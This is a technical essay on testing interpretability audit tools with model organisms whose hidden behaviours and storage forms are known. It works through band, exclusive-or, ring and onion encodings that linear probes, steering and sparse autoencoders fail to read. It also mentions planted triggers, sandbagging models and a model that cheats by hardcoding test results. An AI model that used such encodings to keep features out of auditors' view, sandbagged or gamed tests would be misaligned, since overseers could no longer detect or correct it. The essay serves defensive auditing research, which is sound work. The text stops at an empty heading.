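# Test models with planted nonlinear encodings for checking interpretability audit tools

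## Why audit tools are tested on models whose secrets are known

In an interpretability audit, auditors examine the numbers that a trained neural network computes and try to learn whether the model has an objective its developers never intended, a trigger that changes its behaviour, or knowledge that its answers leave out. Most of their tools rely on the assumption that the network stores each concept as a direction, which means that a weighted sum of those numbers is enough to read the concept. Networks can also store information in other ways. To test the tools on such cases, researchers build networks that store a known piece of information in one of these other ways, run the tools on them, and compare the output with the information they planted.

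Specially built models are necessary because nobody can check an audit of an ordinary one. Suppose an auditor examines a commercial language model and reports no hidden objective. There may be none, or the tool may have missed it. The developers can't say which, because training adjusted billions of numbers until the outputs looked right, and nobody has a list of what the model learned. A report that does find a hidden objective is just as hard to check. According to *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) has learned an unknown program, so it is unclear whether an interpretation of that program has succeeded.

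To test an audit tool against a known answer, researchers use a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known hidden behaviour. Its makers' knowledge of what they planted is the ground truth. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a public collection of 56 such language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring one country's interests. Researchers often use these models in an auditing game, which *Would this change your answer?* (2026) defines as measuring a tool by how much it helps an auditor uncover the behaviour. The same paper warns that it is unclear whether help measured on implanted behaviours carries over to behaviours that arise naturally.

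### What the tools read

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In a transformer, every layer reads from a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its result to it. Lindner and colleagues compare the residual stream to a memory that earlier layers use to pass information to later ones. Audit tools mostly work on a copy of the residual stream taken at one layer. They look for features, which are properties of the input or of the model's plans that the network represents internally.

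The simplest tool is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict a feature from activations. The researcher collects activations from inputs with and without the feature, then fits a weight for each activation value so that the weighted sum is above a threshold when the feature is present and below it when the feature is absent. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), Alain and Bengio showed in 2016 that such classifiers got better at detecting features like the presence of a cat in deeper layers of vision models. A probe needs labelled examples, so the auditor must already suspect what to look for.

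Whereas a probe only reads a model's activations, steering adds a fixed vector to them to change what the model does. For one of their steering tools, Sheshadri and colleagues ran pairs of honest and dishonest responses through the model, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the difference at layer 40 while the model was generating its answers. The hope is that a model steered towards honesty will admit its secret.

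A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels, that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The researcher then tries to name a direction by looking at the texts on which it is active. The best-known example is a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Increasing its strength made the model write more about the bridge.

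The logit lens takes even less computation. A language model ends its computation by multiplying its last activation by a matrix, which produces a score for every word in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies that matrix to an activation from the middle of the network to show which words score highest at that point.

All of these methods lean on directions and weighted sums. The activation oracle is different: it is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In the version built by Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, the researcher copies activations out of the target model and writes a prompt for the oracle that contains a placeholder for each of them, followed by a question in ordinary English. Early in the oracle's own processing, the system adds each copied vector v to the oracle's activation h at the matching placeholder,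 rescaled to the length of h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

In the demonstration, the target model gives hints about a secret word without ever saying it. When asked about the target's activations, the oracle names the word ("tree"). Across twenty such models, the oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

An oracle is itself a deep network, so it isn't restricted to weighted sums and might read encodings that a probe misses. However, dividing by ‖v‖ in the formula removes the overall length of the target's activation, so the oracle can't recover a feature stored purely in that length. If an oracle doesn't report a feature, the activation may still represent it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words. When oracles do answer, the answers can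 be hard to score. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

### Some concepts or all of them

Searching for directions in a network's activation space makes sense under an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Lewis Smith, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which some of the features a network uses are directions in that space, from a strong form, in which all of them are.

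Whether a model represents all of its features as directions, or only some, matters for an audit. If the strong form held, auditors could in principle list every direction a model uses, check each for danger, and declare the model safe. Smith pointed out that researchers had proposed roughly this strategy, and that it is doubtful if the strong form fails. Under the weak form, finding a suspicious direction is still informative, but finding none rules out only one way the model could store dangerous information.

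Much evidence supports the weak form, but the strong form has counterexamples. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) found that small recurrent networks (an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time) stored several tokens in the same directions at different scales, like the layers of an onion. Smith was criticizing the strong form combined with the further idea that every direction stands for a concept people can interpret. In a later review, Smith judged that "is wrong" would have been better in the title than "could be wrong".

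Much of the field carries on as if the matter were settled. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that use the phrase, 447 of them from 2025, and found that a substantial fraction invoke the hypothesis simply to justify linear tools. They also complain, fairly, that the weak form is almost impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be dismissed as not one of the "some". Their remedy is to make the claim local. Fix a model, a layer, a feature y and a set of inputs. The feature is linearly represented there if weights W and an offset b exist such that

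E[ℓ(W·a(x) + b, y(x))] ≤ ε

where a(x) is the activation for input x, ℓ measures the error of the readout, E averages it over the inputs, and ε is the error one is willing to tolerate. When the readout is a yes-or-no probe and ℓ counts mistakes, this just says that the probe's error rate is at most ε. It makes no claim that the network goes on to use the feature, which takes a separate experiment in which someone alters the representation and watches the output.

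The survey recounts a case where the choice of feature greatly changed the result. Nanda and colleagues trained probes on a small transformer that had learned from records of the board game Othello. The probes were 62 to 75% accurate at telling black stones from white, but reached 99% at telling the current player's stones from the opponent's. A stone's colour depends on both whose stone it is and whose turn it is, and no weighted sum of those two facts yields it. The activations encoded the board, but an auditor who had tested only for colour could easily have concluded that the network barely tracked it.

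An audit depends on whether the feature the auditor cares about, such as a hidden loyalty, is stored linearly in the model being audited. Evidence that sentiment or geography is linear in some other model does not establish this. A nonlinear encoding is a problem for the auditor because the feature is present in the activations, but no single weighted sum of them reads it reliably.

### Behaviour, algorithm and storage form

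People who build test models can fix different things about them, and the word "planted" covers all of these.

Builders of test models usually plant a behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models either on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or on documents that describe it. Both methods specify what the model should do but not how it should do it internally, so the builders can verify that the behaviour is there without knowing which layer carries it or in what form. The same is true of hidden-objective audits, in which teams of researchers try to discover a goal that others have trained into a language model. *Pando* (2026) specifies the behaviour much more precisely, using models that answer yes or no according to a known decision tree, for example on whether to buy a car with given attributes. But a network can give the same answer as a decision tree on every input without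 following the tree's steps internally.

A builder can also plant the algorithm. Lindner and colleagues wrote a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One of their programs computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. In the compiled model, one layer marks each x with a 1, and a later layer averages the marks. Every step is known because no training took place. The storage is also known, but the compiler always gives each variable its own subspace of the residual stream, which makes the model about as easy as possible for linear tools to analyze.

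Third, the builder can plant both a feature and the form in which the network stores it. One such form is a magnitude code, where the size of a component carries the value and its direction or sign does not. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, for example, uses a small text classifier that stores seven of its eight features linearly at a certain layer and one differently.

Test suites rarely check how a model stores what it learned. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) tabulates what eleven earlier projects with planted behaviours measured. All eleven reported how often the behaviour appears. Three reported checking the activations, one fully and two partially. That check tests whether fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) has left an obvious trace, but not the form in which the model stores what it learned.

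The omission matters most when a tool fails. If an SAE doesn't help the auditor on a model with a planted behaviour, the feature may have a nonlinear encoding, the SAE may be a poor one, or the auditor may have misread good evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues saw such a misreading on a model that cheats at programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. Their SAE turned up features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the automated investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles. A builder who has fixed only the behaviour often cannot tell which explanation is right. Fixing the storage form as well lets the builder test the first explanation properly.

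### Four ways a test can come out

Once the truth is known, every run of a tool falls into one of four boxes.

| | Tool reports the feature | Tool does not report it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | Hit | Miss |
| Feature absent | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Planted models test only whether a tool detects a feature that is present. A tool that reported a hidden objective in every model would score perfectly on a suite where every model has one. Measuring false alarms requires clean controls, meaning models or inputs known to lack the feature, and many evaluations do without them. In AuditBench, all 56 models carry a planted behaviour, and a run counts as a success if any of the investigator's ten final guesses is right, so the other nine can be wrong without penalty. False alarms still lowered the success rate by misleading the investigator. Steering models towards honesty cut it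 from 35.5% to 22.3%, partly because steered models often produced false confessions of misalignment.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included clean models. The auditors received five models, two of which had been trained to hide their abilities on some tests. The other three were benign but had odd habits, such as piling up double negatives. In the first phase, the auditors flagged all three benign models and missed one of the two sandbagging models. Five models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate an error rate. But if the game had included only the two sandbagging models, the result would have been one caught out of two, and nobody would have learned that a flag from these auditors was weak evidence of sandbagging.

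The most extreme clean control is a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper collects cases where probes, SAEs and even causal methods return plausible findings from networks with random weights. In its own small demonstration, a probe on a randomly initialised language model predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. The probe may be reading something real, because a random network still passes along information about its input words, and sentiment depends on words. But the network has not learned to compute sentiment, and a learned computation can't be distinguished from passed-along word information by the probe's score alone.

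A tool that never reports anything passes every clean control, so *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures both the share of empty candidates a test accepts and the share of genuine ones. In one experiment, on simplified descriptions of physical systems, a pair of criteria accepted none of 72 empty candidates and all 24 genuine ones. When the genuine candidates had to be estimated from data instead of being supplied, the same criteria accepted only 17 of the 24. Clean controls alone would not have shown this drop. The paper's SAE experiment also raises the question of what should count as a hit. The usual way of naming a direction, by the words on which it is unusually active, rejected all 16 fake directions. But when the researchers removed the accepted directions from the model, only 45% of those they could evaluate affected the predicted word in the way the name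 implied, compared with 0.5% of matched control directions.

The same model can serve as its own clean control. Wang and colleagues run one model on matched inputs with and without the trigger, and expect the planted behaviour only when the trigger is present. A planted storage form can also be compared with other features in the same network. In BlueDot's classifier, the seven linear features show that the linear probe works at that layer. Igor Pereverzev's write-up *One axis and two features* reports that a linear probe reaches an AUC of only 0.487 on the eighth feature, where 0.5 is guessing, while a small neural network reading the same activations reaches 0.987. Neither a faulty probe nor missing information is therefore a good explanation for the linear probe's failure on that feature.

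## What linear tools can and cannot see in each kind of encoding

Whether a weighted sum can read a feature depends on where the network puts inputs with and without the feature. For simple encodings, we can work this out in a few lines of arithmetic, and we can predict what steering and SAEs will do with the same arithmetic. It also explains why the linear probe failed on BlueDot's eighth feature.

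### A number along a direction

The term "magnitude code" makes it sound as if linear tools should always fail on a feature stored as a size. Often they don't. Suppose a network stores a number v by adding v copies of a fixed unit vector u to the activation:

a = v·u + r

where r is everything else in the activation and lies at right angles to u. The weighted sum u·a then equals v. Linear regression recovers the number exactly, and a threshold on the same sum answers any question of the form "is v greater than 5?"

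The usual definition of a linear representation includes this case. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah counts a representation as linear if features combine by addition and a more intense feature has a longer vector. Language models seem to store the values of numbers roughly this way. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) found that two-layer neural networks had no clear advantage over linear probes at reading those values from activations.

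If the question is instead "is v between 4 and 6?", the activations are the same, but a single threshold on v can't answer it, because the answer is "no" for both low and high values. A linear probe can therefore read the value of v but can't detect whether v is in that range. So knowing that a feature is "magnitude-coded" isn't enough for an auditor to tell whether a linear probe will work. The auditor also needs to know what question the readout has to answer.

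### A band around zero

Suppose a model receives requests in English and French, and its builder has planted a trigger that changes its behaviour. At one layer, the projection p = u·a onto a single axis takes four values, each on a quarter of the inputs:

| Input | p | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| English, no trigger | +1 | absent |
| English, trigger | +0.2 | present |
| French, trigger | −0.2 | present |
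| French, no trigger | −1 | absent |

The sign of p gives the language and its magnitude gives the trigger. This illustration is original, as are the calculations in the rest of the section unless a source is cited.

Many linear tools start from the difference between the average activations with and without the feature. The average of p is (0.2 − 0.2)/2 = 0 with the trigger and (1 − 1)/2 = 0 without it. The difference-of-means vector is therefore zero, so it gives the auditor no direction to probe or steer in.

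Logistic regression, the standard way of fitting a linear probe, does no better. It models the probability of the trigger as σ(wp + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and adjusts w and b to minimise its average loss. With y = 1 for inputs that have the trigger and y = 0 for the others, the slope of that loss with respect to w is

E[(σ(wp + b) − y)·p]

At w = 0 and b = 0 this becomes ½E[p] − E[yp], and both terms are zero. The slope with respect to b is also zero, because half of the inputs have the trigger. The loss is convex, so this point is its minimum. The fitted probe gives every input a probability of one half, so its AUC is exactly 0.5.

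This result does not depend on the particular numbers. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear predictor can beat a constant one under any convex loss if and only if every class has the same mean activation. The proof that equal means are sufficient is short. Because the loss is convex, a linear predictor's average loss within a class is at least as large as its loss at the class's average score. That average score is the predictor's output at the class mean, so it is the same for every class when the class means are equal. A constant predictor that outputs this score therefore does at least as well.

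The theorem doesn't cover accuracy, because counting mistakes is not a convex loss. On the four points, the rule "trigger if p is below 0.6" is wrong only about French without the trigger, so it is 75% accurate, and no other threshold does better. As a score, p still has an AUC of 0.5, because each input with the trigger lies above one of the two inputs without it and below the other. An auditor would therefore report a partial success after searching over thresholds, but nothing after fitting a logistic probe.

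The AUC of 0.5 for p itself depends on the symmetry of the example. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative by AUC when the means are equal. Suppose all inputs with the trigger sit at 0, while inputs without it sit at −1 two times out of three and at +2 otherwise. Both means are 0, so a fitted logistic probe is again constant, but p ranks a random input with the trigger above a random one without it two times out of three. The paper also notes that the guarantee holds only on the data whose means coincide. On new data a probe's AUC will be close to 0.5 but not exactly 0.5, which is consistent with the 0.487 for BlueDot's eighth feature.

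Squaring the projection p separates the two cases. p² is 0.04 with the trigger and 1 without it, so any threshold between those values classifies every input correctly.

Splitting the inputs by language also works. Among the English requests, the trigger sits at 0.2 and its absence at 1, so a linear probe separates them perfectly. Another linear probe does the same among the French requests, with the opposite sign. The signals cancel only when the auditor pools the two languages. He and colleagues found a weaker version of this effect in chest X-rays. They used LEACE, the erasure method that Belrose and colleagues derived from their theorem, to remove the linear trace of whether the patient had a chest tube from image models' activations. A probe on the pooled data then predicted the tube less well than the diagnosis alone did, but a probe could still detect the tube among patients with the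 same diagnosis. An auditor can easily split the inputs this way if they can guess the second feature, but not if it is unknown.

### Adding a vector to the four points

If a feature has a linear encoding with weights w, adding a steering vector d changes the feature's score by w·d on every input. This is why researchers can describe a steering vector as one that "adds honesty" or "removes refusal".

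In the band code the relevant score is p². Adding δ to the projection changes that score by

(p + δ)² − p² = 2δp + δ²

which depends on p. The table shows what happens at δ = 0.8 if the later layers treat any projection within 0.6 of zero as the trigger.

| Input | p before | p after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, trigger | +0.2 | +1.0 | trigger removed |
| English, no trigger | +1.0 | +1.8 | still no trigger, at a value the model never produces |
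| French, trigger | −0.2 | +0.6 | on the boundary, and the language now reads as English |
| French, no trigger | −1.0 | −0.2 | trigger created |

Adding this vector removes the trigger from English requests but adds it to French requests that lack it. A researcher could easily choose the vector in good faith, because subtracting the English activations with the trigger from those without it gives exactly +0.8 along u. If the researcher counted only how many of the four inputs had the trigger before and after, the total would fall from two to one, or stay at two if the boundary case counts. Neither total would show that the trigger had disappeared from one input and appeared in another.

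Multiplying or dividing the projection by a constant can have the same effect on every input. Dividing it by five moves ±1 to ±0.2 and ±0.2 to ±0.04, so every input has the trigger and keeps its language. Multiplying it by five removes the trigger from every input. A researcher who knows about the band could make either edit in a line of code, but ordinary steering cannot reproduce them because it adds to the projection instead of scaling it.

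### What a sparse autoencoder does with the four points

An SAE first computes a list of numbers called latents, one for each direction in its dictionary, and then uses them to rebuild the activation:

z = g(Wᵀa + b),  â = Dz + c

The columns of D are the dictionary directions, here of length one, and b and c are offsets. In the standard version, g is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is active exactly where one weighted sum exceeds one threshold. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) concluded that ReLU SAEs and a variant called JumpReLU assume that every concept is linearly separable from the others.

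On a single axis, such a latent is active either everywhere above some threshold or everywhere below it. Any such range that includes both +0.2 and −0.2 also includes +1 or −1, so no latent can be active exactly when the trigger is present.

Training gives the SAE no reason to miss these latents. It minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the sum of the latents:

‖a − â‖² + λ·Σz

Two latents are enough for a perfect reconstruction here: max(0, p), with direction +u, and max(0, −p), with direction −u. One is active on English requests and the other on French ones, and their sum averages 0.6 over the four inputs. Moving the offset c a little gives other solutions with the same loss, but none of them has a latent for the trigger either. A researcher who names latents by the texts that activate them most strongly would correctly call these two "English" and "French". The trigger appears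 only as unusually weak activity in either latent, which those texts never show. If λ is large enough, the SAE reconstructs ±0.2 as zero, and neither latent is active when the trigger is present.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the general rule in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. It depends on the convex hull of a set of points, which on a line is the interval between the outermost two. One ReLU latent can isolate a concept only if the concept's hull doesn't touch the hull of everything else. The trigger's hull runs from −0.2 to 0.2, inside the other hull from −1 to 1, so one latent can't isolate it. Several latents can isolate a concept jointly, by all being active at once, under the weaker condition that the concept's hull contains none of the other points. The trigger meets this condition because no other points lie between −0.2 and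 0.2.

One pair that does the job is max(0, (1 + p)/2) with direction +u and max(0, (1 − p)/2) with direction −u. Their difference is p on all four inputs, so the reconstruction is again perfect, and both are active at once only when the trigger is present. But their sum is 1 on every input, against an average of 0.6 for the English and French latents, so the sparsity penalty steers training away from the pair that would have helped the auditor. The theorems of Zhang and colleagues likewise cover which concepts latents could represent, not which ones training will find, although in their test on a concept surrounded by others, combining seven latents instead of one raised the F1 score (where 1 is perfect) from 0.405 to 0.887.

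Changing the SAE's nonlinearity helps with some codes. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest latents, so whether one is active depends on the size of the others. According to Hindupur and colleagues, this lets it separate concepts that lie at different angles, even when no single threshold could. TopK doesn't help here because English requests with and without the trigger lie at the same angle and differ only in length. Hindupur and colleagues also propose an SAE whose latents depend on the distance between the activation and a set of learned points. Such an SAE could put a point at each of the four positions, which would give the trigger two latents of its own, one for each language.

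### Exclusive-or and rings

In a conjunctive code, reading the hidden feature requires reading another feature too. Let x₁ and x₂ be two features, each +1 or −1, stored on perpendicular axes, and let the hidden feature be present when they differ. It is present at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and absent at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both class means are (0, 0), so the equal-means theorem applies and a logistic probe learns nothing, though a single threshold can again classify three of the four points correctly.

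No choice of weights can classify all four points correctly. For any weights, the scores of the two "present" points add up to zero, and so do the scores of the two "absent" points. If both "present" scores were above a threshold and both "absent" scores were below it, the first sum would have to be larger than the second, but both sums are zero.

An exclusive-or code is a band code along the diagonal, because the sum x₁ + x₂ is 0 when the features differ and ±2 when they agree. Steering therefore has the same uneven effect. Changing x₁ from −1 to 1 creates the hidden feature when x₂ is −1 and removes it when x₂ is 1.

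An SAE works better on exclusive-or than on the band on one axis. The four points are the corners of a square, and a straight line can separate any corner from the rest, so each point can have its own latent. This solution has a lower sparsity penalty, because a single latent along the diagonal adds √2 per input, while separate latents for x₁ and x₂ add 2 in total. The hidden feature is then split between two latents, one for "x₁ without x₂" and one for "x₂ without x₁". An auditor who looked at both might work out what they have in common.

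A feature can be the exclusive-or of two others and still be stored linearly. If the network computes whether x₁ and x₂ differ and stores the answer on a third axis, a weighted sum can recover it. The Othello network apparently did not store stone colour this way.

A ring code extends the band to two axes:

a = R·(cos θ, sin θ)

The angle θ encodes another feature, and the hidden feature sets the radius R, say 0.2 when it is present and 1 when it is absent. If the angles are evenly spread, both class means lie at the centre. A weighted sum in the direction φ gives R·cos(θ − φ), which is symmetric around zero for both rings, so its AUC is 0.5. The best single threshold puts the whole inner ring on one side and 44% of the outer ring on the other, for an accuracy of 72%. If θ can take only two opposite values, the rings reduce to the four points on the axis.

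Linear tools also handle some circular codes well. Suppose a network places the seven days of the week around a circle and encodes the day by angle. Each day is a corner of a heptagon, so one weighted sum and a threshold can separate Tuesday from the other six. Olah likewise writes in Anthropic's notes that a feature with several dimensions can still be linear if changes in meaning move the activation around and changes in intensity move it in or out. An auditor can therefore learn little from a circle in a plot without knowing whether the angle or the radius encodes the feature in question.

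### The algebra of an onion

An onion representation stores a sequence of items by adding up their vectors at shrinking scales:

h = E[i₁] + γ·E[i₂] + γ²·E[i₃] + …

Here E[i] is the vector for token i, and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. Every position uses the same vectors, so only the scale shows which position a token came from. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* found trained networks storing sequences in roughly this way and includes a toy model with γ = 0.4. For long sequences, γ has to be below 0.5 so that the later tokens can't outweigh the first, whose scale is 1. The later scales add up to less than γ/(1 − γ), which is about 0.67 for γ = 0.4. If γ is above 0.5, their sum can exceed 1 in a long enough sequence.

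A weighted sum can therefore read the first token, at least when the token vectors point in sufficiently different directions, but it can't read the second, whatever the vectors are. To see why, suppose some weighted sum is above a threshold exactly when the second token is t. Let s be another token, and let S and T be the contributions of s and t to the sum at full scale. The sequence "s, t" must score higher than "s, s", so S + γT > S + γS, which means T > S. But "s, t" must also score higher than "t, s", so S + γT > T + γS, which means S > T, a contradiction.

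*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* distinguishes linear representation, where the activation is a sum of fixed vectors multiplied by feature values, from linear accessibility, where a weighted sum of the activation's entries recovers each value. An onion is a linear representation, with γE[t] as the vector for "t is in second place". It is not linearly accessible, because the vector for "t is in first place" points in the same direction. Any linear probe that responds to t in second place responds 1/γ times as strongly to t in first place, so for an auditor the second item has a nonlinear encoding.

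Unlike the trigger, though, the second item leaves a linear trace. The four points from the trigger example can show this, because they are also a two-item onion:

p = 0.6·x₁ + 0.4·x₂

with x₁ and x₂ equal to +1 or −1 (the constant γ is 2/3, which is small enough for two items). The first item is the language. The second is +1 at the points +1 and −0.2, and −1 at the other two. Its class means are +0.4 and −0.4, so a logistic probe does learn something. The trigger is present exactly where the two items differ, which makes it their exclusive-or. One axis thus carries three features, and a linear probe does very differently on them:

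| Feature | Points on the positive side | AUC of the best linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Language (first item) | +1, +0.2 | 1 |
| Second item | +1, −0.2 | 0.75 |
| Trigger (exclusive-or of the two) | +0.2, −0.2 | 0.5 |

A larger vocabulary can make the trace look deceptively good. For two-item sequences drawn at random from 30 tokens with orthogonal vectors, and γ = 0.4, a probe for "t is in second place" has an AUC of about 0.97, because it goes wrong only when t is in first place. But if we use the same probes to identify the second token by taking the highest score, we get the first token every time.

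To replace s with t in position j of an onion encoding, a researcher adds γʲ⁻¹·(E[t] − E[s]). This vector has the same direction for every position, and only its length determines which position changes. Researchers usually lengthen a steering vector to strengthen its effect, but lengthening this one changes a different item.

### The readout that undoes each code

For each of these encodings there is a simple formula that reads the feature perfectly, once somebody knows the axes.

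| Code | Readout |
|---|---|
| Number along a direction | u·a |
| Band around zero | (u·a)² |
| Exclusive-or | (u₁·a)·(u₂·a) |
| Ring read by its radius | (u₁·a)² + (u₂·a)² |
| Onion | read the largest item, subtract it, repeat |

A band centred somewhere else needs only a shift, so "is v between 4 and 6?" becomes "is (v − 5)² below 1?"

The band, exclusive-or and ring readouts are all sums of products of two activation values. An auditor who doesn't know the axes can therefore cover all three with one quadratic probe, which *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) defines as a linear probe on the activation values plus every product of two values, including squares. But an activation with 64 values has 2,080 of these products, and one with 4,096 values has about 8.4 million, far more than the number of labelled examples most auditors have.

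More flexible probes can do worse than linear ones for this reason. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) compared the two on language model activations in 72 settings with 300 examples each. AUC was typically 0.068 lower for a kernel-based classifier than for the linear probe, and 0.015 lower for a small neural network. The neural network beat the linear probe by more than 0.005 in only four settings, and the kernel classifier did so in none. This is mainly a problem for audits of ordinary models, because the builder of a test model knows the labels and can usually generate as many examples as a quadratic probe needs. Even then, a low score shows only that this family of probes has trouble reading the feature, which may still be there, as *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* cautions.

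In the two-item onion example, the second item's sign goes −, +, −, + along the axis from −1 to +1. A quadratic function can cross a threshold at most twice, so matching these three switches requires a cubic. With two possible tokens per position and all items on one axis, the k-th item switches 2ᵏ − 1 times, so the ninth item would require a polynomial of degree 511.

Peeling takes nine simple steps. For example, at the point −0.2, the negative sign gives x₁ = −1. Subtracting 0.6·x₁ leaves +0.4, whose sign gives x₂ = +1. Csordás and colleagues trained a version of this procedure for their two smallest networks, and it recovered 92% and 97% of whole sequences. A general-purpose neural network probe, which had to produce the entire sequence at once, recovered 2% and 4%.

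## Why a positive result from a more powerful tool can mislead

A tool that computes more than weighted sums can read features that a weighted sum can't, as a small neural network did with BlueDot's eighth feature. But such a tool can also compute features that the audited network never uses.

A network can store two features, x₁ and x₂, on perpendicular axes u₁ and u₂ and never use their exclusive-or. The quadratic readout (u₁·a)·(u₂·a) still recovers the exclusive-or perfectly, because the probe does the multiplication itself. A network with a planted exclusive-or code has the same four activation points and differs only in what its later layers do with them, so no probe at this layer can distinguish the two networks. Researchers therefore also change the activations and observe the effect on the output.

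### Swapping part of an activation

Suppose a network receives four items and answers "yes" if "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" are both true or both false. An auditor suspects that the network evaluates each statement separately and then compares the results. To test this with an interchange intervention, the auditor runs the network on a base input and a source input, replaces the part of the base activation that supposedly stores the first statement's truth value with the same part from the source, and lets the network finish. If the auditor is right, the answer flips exactly when the two inputs differ on that statement. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the hypothesised algorithm predicts.

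The auditor also has to decide which part to swap, since a network may spread a variable over many neurons. An alignment map φ is an invertible function that rewrites the activation as a new list of numbers of the same length. The auditor assigns some of these numbers to the variable, swaps them, and translates the result back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(swap[φ(h_base), φ(h_source)])

The usual method, distributed alignment search, trains φ to maximize the accuracy. It normally allows only rotations, which assumes that the variable occupies a set of directions. No rotation isolates the radius in a ring code, but in polar coordinates, swapping the radius and keeping the angle changes only the hidden feature. An auditor looking for nonlinear encodings therefore has a good reason to allow curved maps.

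### Why an unrestricted map always fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible function, some φ gives perfect accuracy for any algorithm on any network. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as finite strings of text do.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer (input-injectivity). For transformers with random weights, the paper proves that this holds with probability one, ignoring rounding.
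- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that produces it (output-surjectivity).
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable of the algorithm its own place in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network already solves the task on ordinary inputs.

The proof builds φ in two steps. The first step rewrites the naturally occurring activations so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole activation. This is possible because only countably many activations occur, while a coordinate can take any real value. Each activation belongs to only one input, so each coordinate also determines the value of every variable in the algorithm.

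The second step deals with swaps, which can combine coordinates from different inputs into a list that no input produces. The first step doesn't determine where φ⁻¹ sends such a list, so the proof sends it to an activation that makes the network give whatever answer the algorithm predicts. Output-surjectivity guarantees that such an activation exists.

The resulting φ is a lookup table that contains the algorithm's answers. The network contributes only a distinct activation for each input and at least one activation for each answer. Two rival algorithms for the same task both pass, so passing is not evidence of which one the network runs.

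The nonlinear representation dilemma is that rotations can miss a nonlinear encoding, while unrestricted maps fit everything, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in between. Philosophers faced a version of this problem much earlier. Early accounts held that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping takes the system's states to the computation's states, but a series of "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this was too easy to satisfy. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount this history and argue that the question of what counts as implementing a computation is best studied together with generalization and prediction.

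### What training finds in practice

Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find maps like those in the theorem, using reversible neural networks for φ. On the equality task, rotations gave much lower accuracy at a small network's third layer than at earlier ones, which an auditor could take as a clue to where the network stores the two statements. Nonlinear maps gave close to perfect accuracy at every layer, so they provided no such clue. The most complex maps exceeded 80% accuracy even on networks with random weights.

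In one experiment, the researchers planted one of two formulas in networks. The formulas, "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" and "Q and (P or R)", always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps. The researchers trained the networks so that swapping chosen neurons in the second layer had the effects expected under the planted formula. With rotations, the planted formula scored essentially 100% at that layer, while the other scored about 75%, or about 65% when the formulas' roles were reversed. With nonlinear maps, the difference almost disappeared, so these maps could not have shown which formula the researchers had planted.

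The most striking results are on language models. In the indirect object identification task, a sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and the model has to continue "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person introduced. The researchers tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest learn the task. On models of every size with random weights, nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy. Untrained models can't do the task, so this goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that they can. (As training proceeds, simpler maps become sufficient.)

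Sutter and colleagues caution that their theorem only shows that a suitable φ exists, and they call its construction a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn φ from limited data, or that φ works on new inputs. In the main language experiment, the training and test sentences were different but could contain the same names. When they used separate sets of names, the nonlinear map failed on the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map remained perfect, and a rotation also did reasonably well.

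For an auditor, I would have put the experiment with new names first, because the new names make a random network fail a test it otherwise passes. However, the experiment covers only one task and one model size, and poor training can also cause a failure to find a map. In a separate check, the researchers found no good map for one of five trained models, even though that model had learned the task, and they suspected their training settings.

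### False alarms from linear tools

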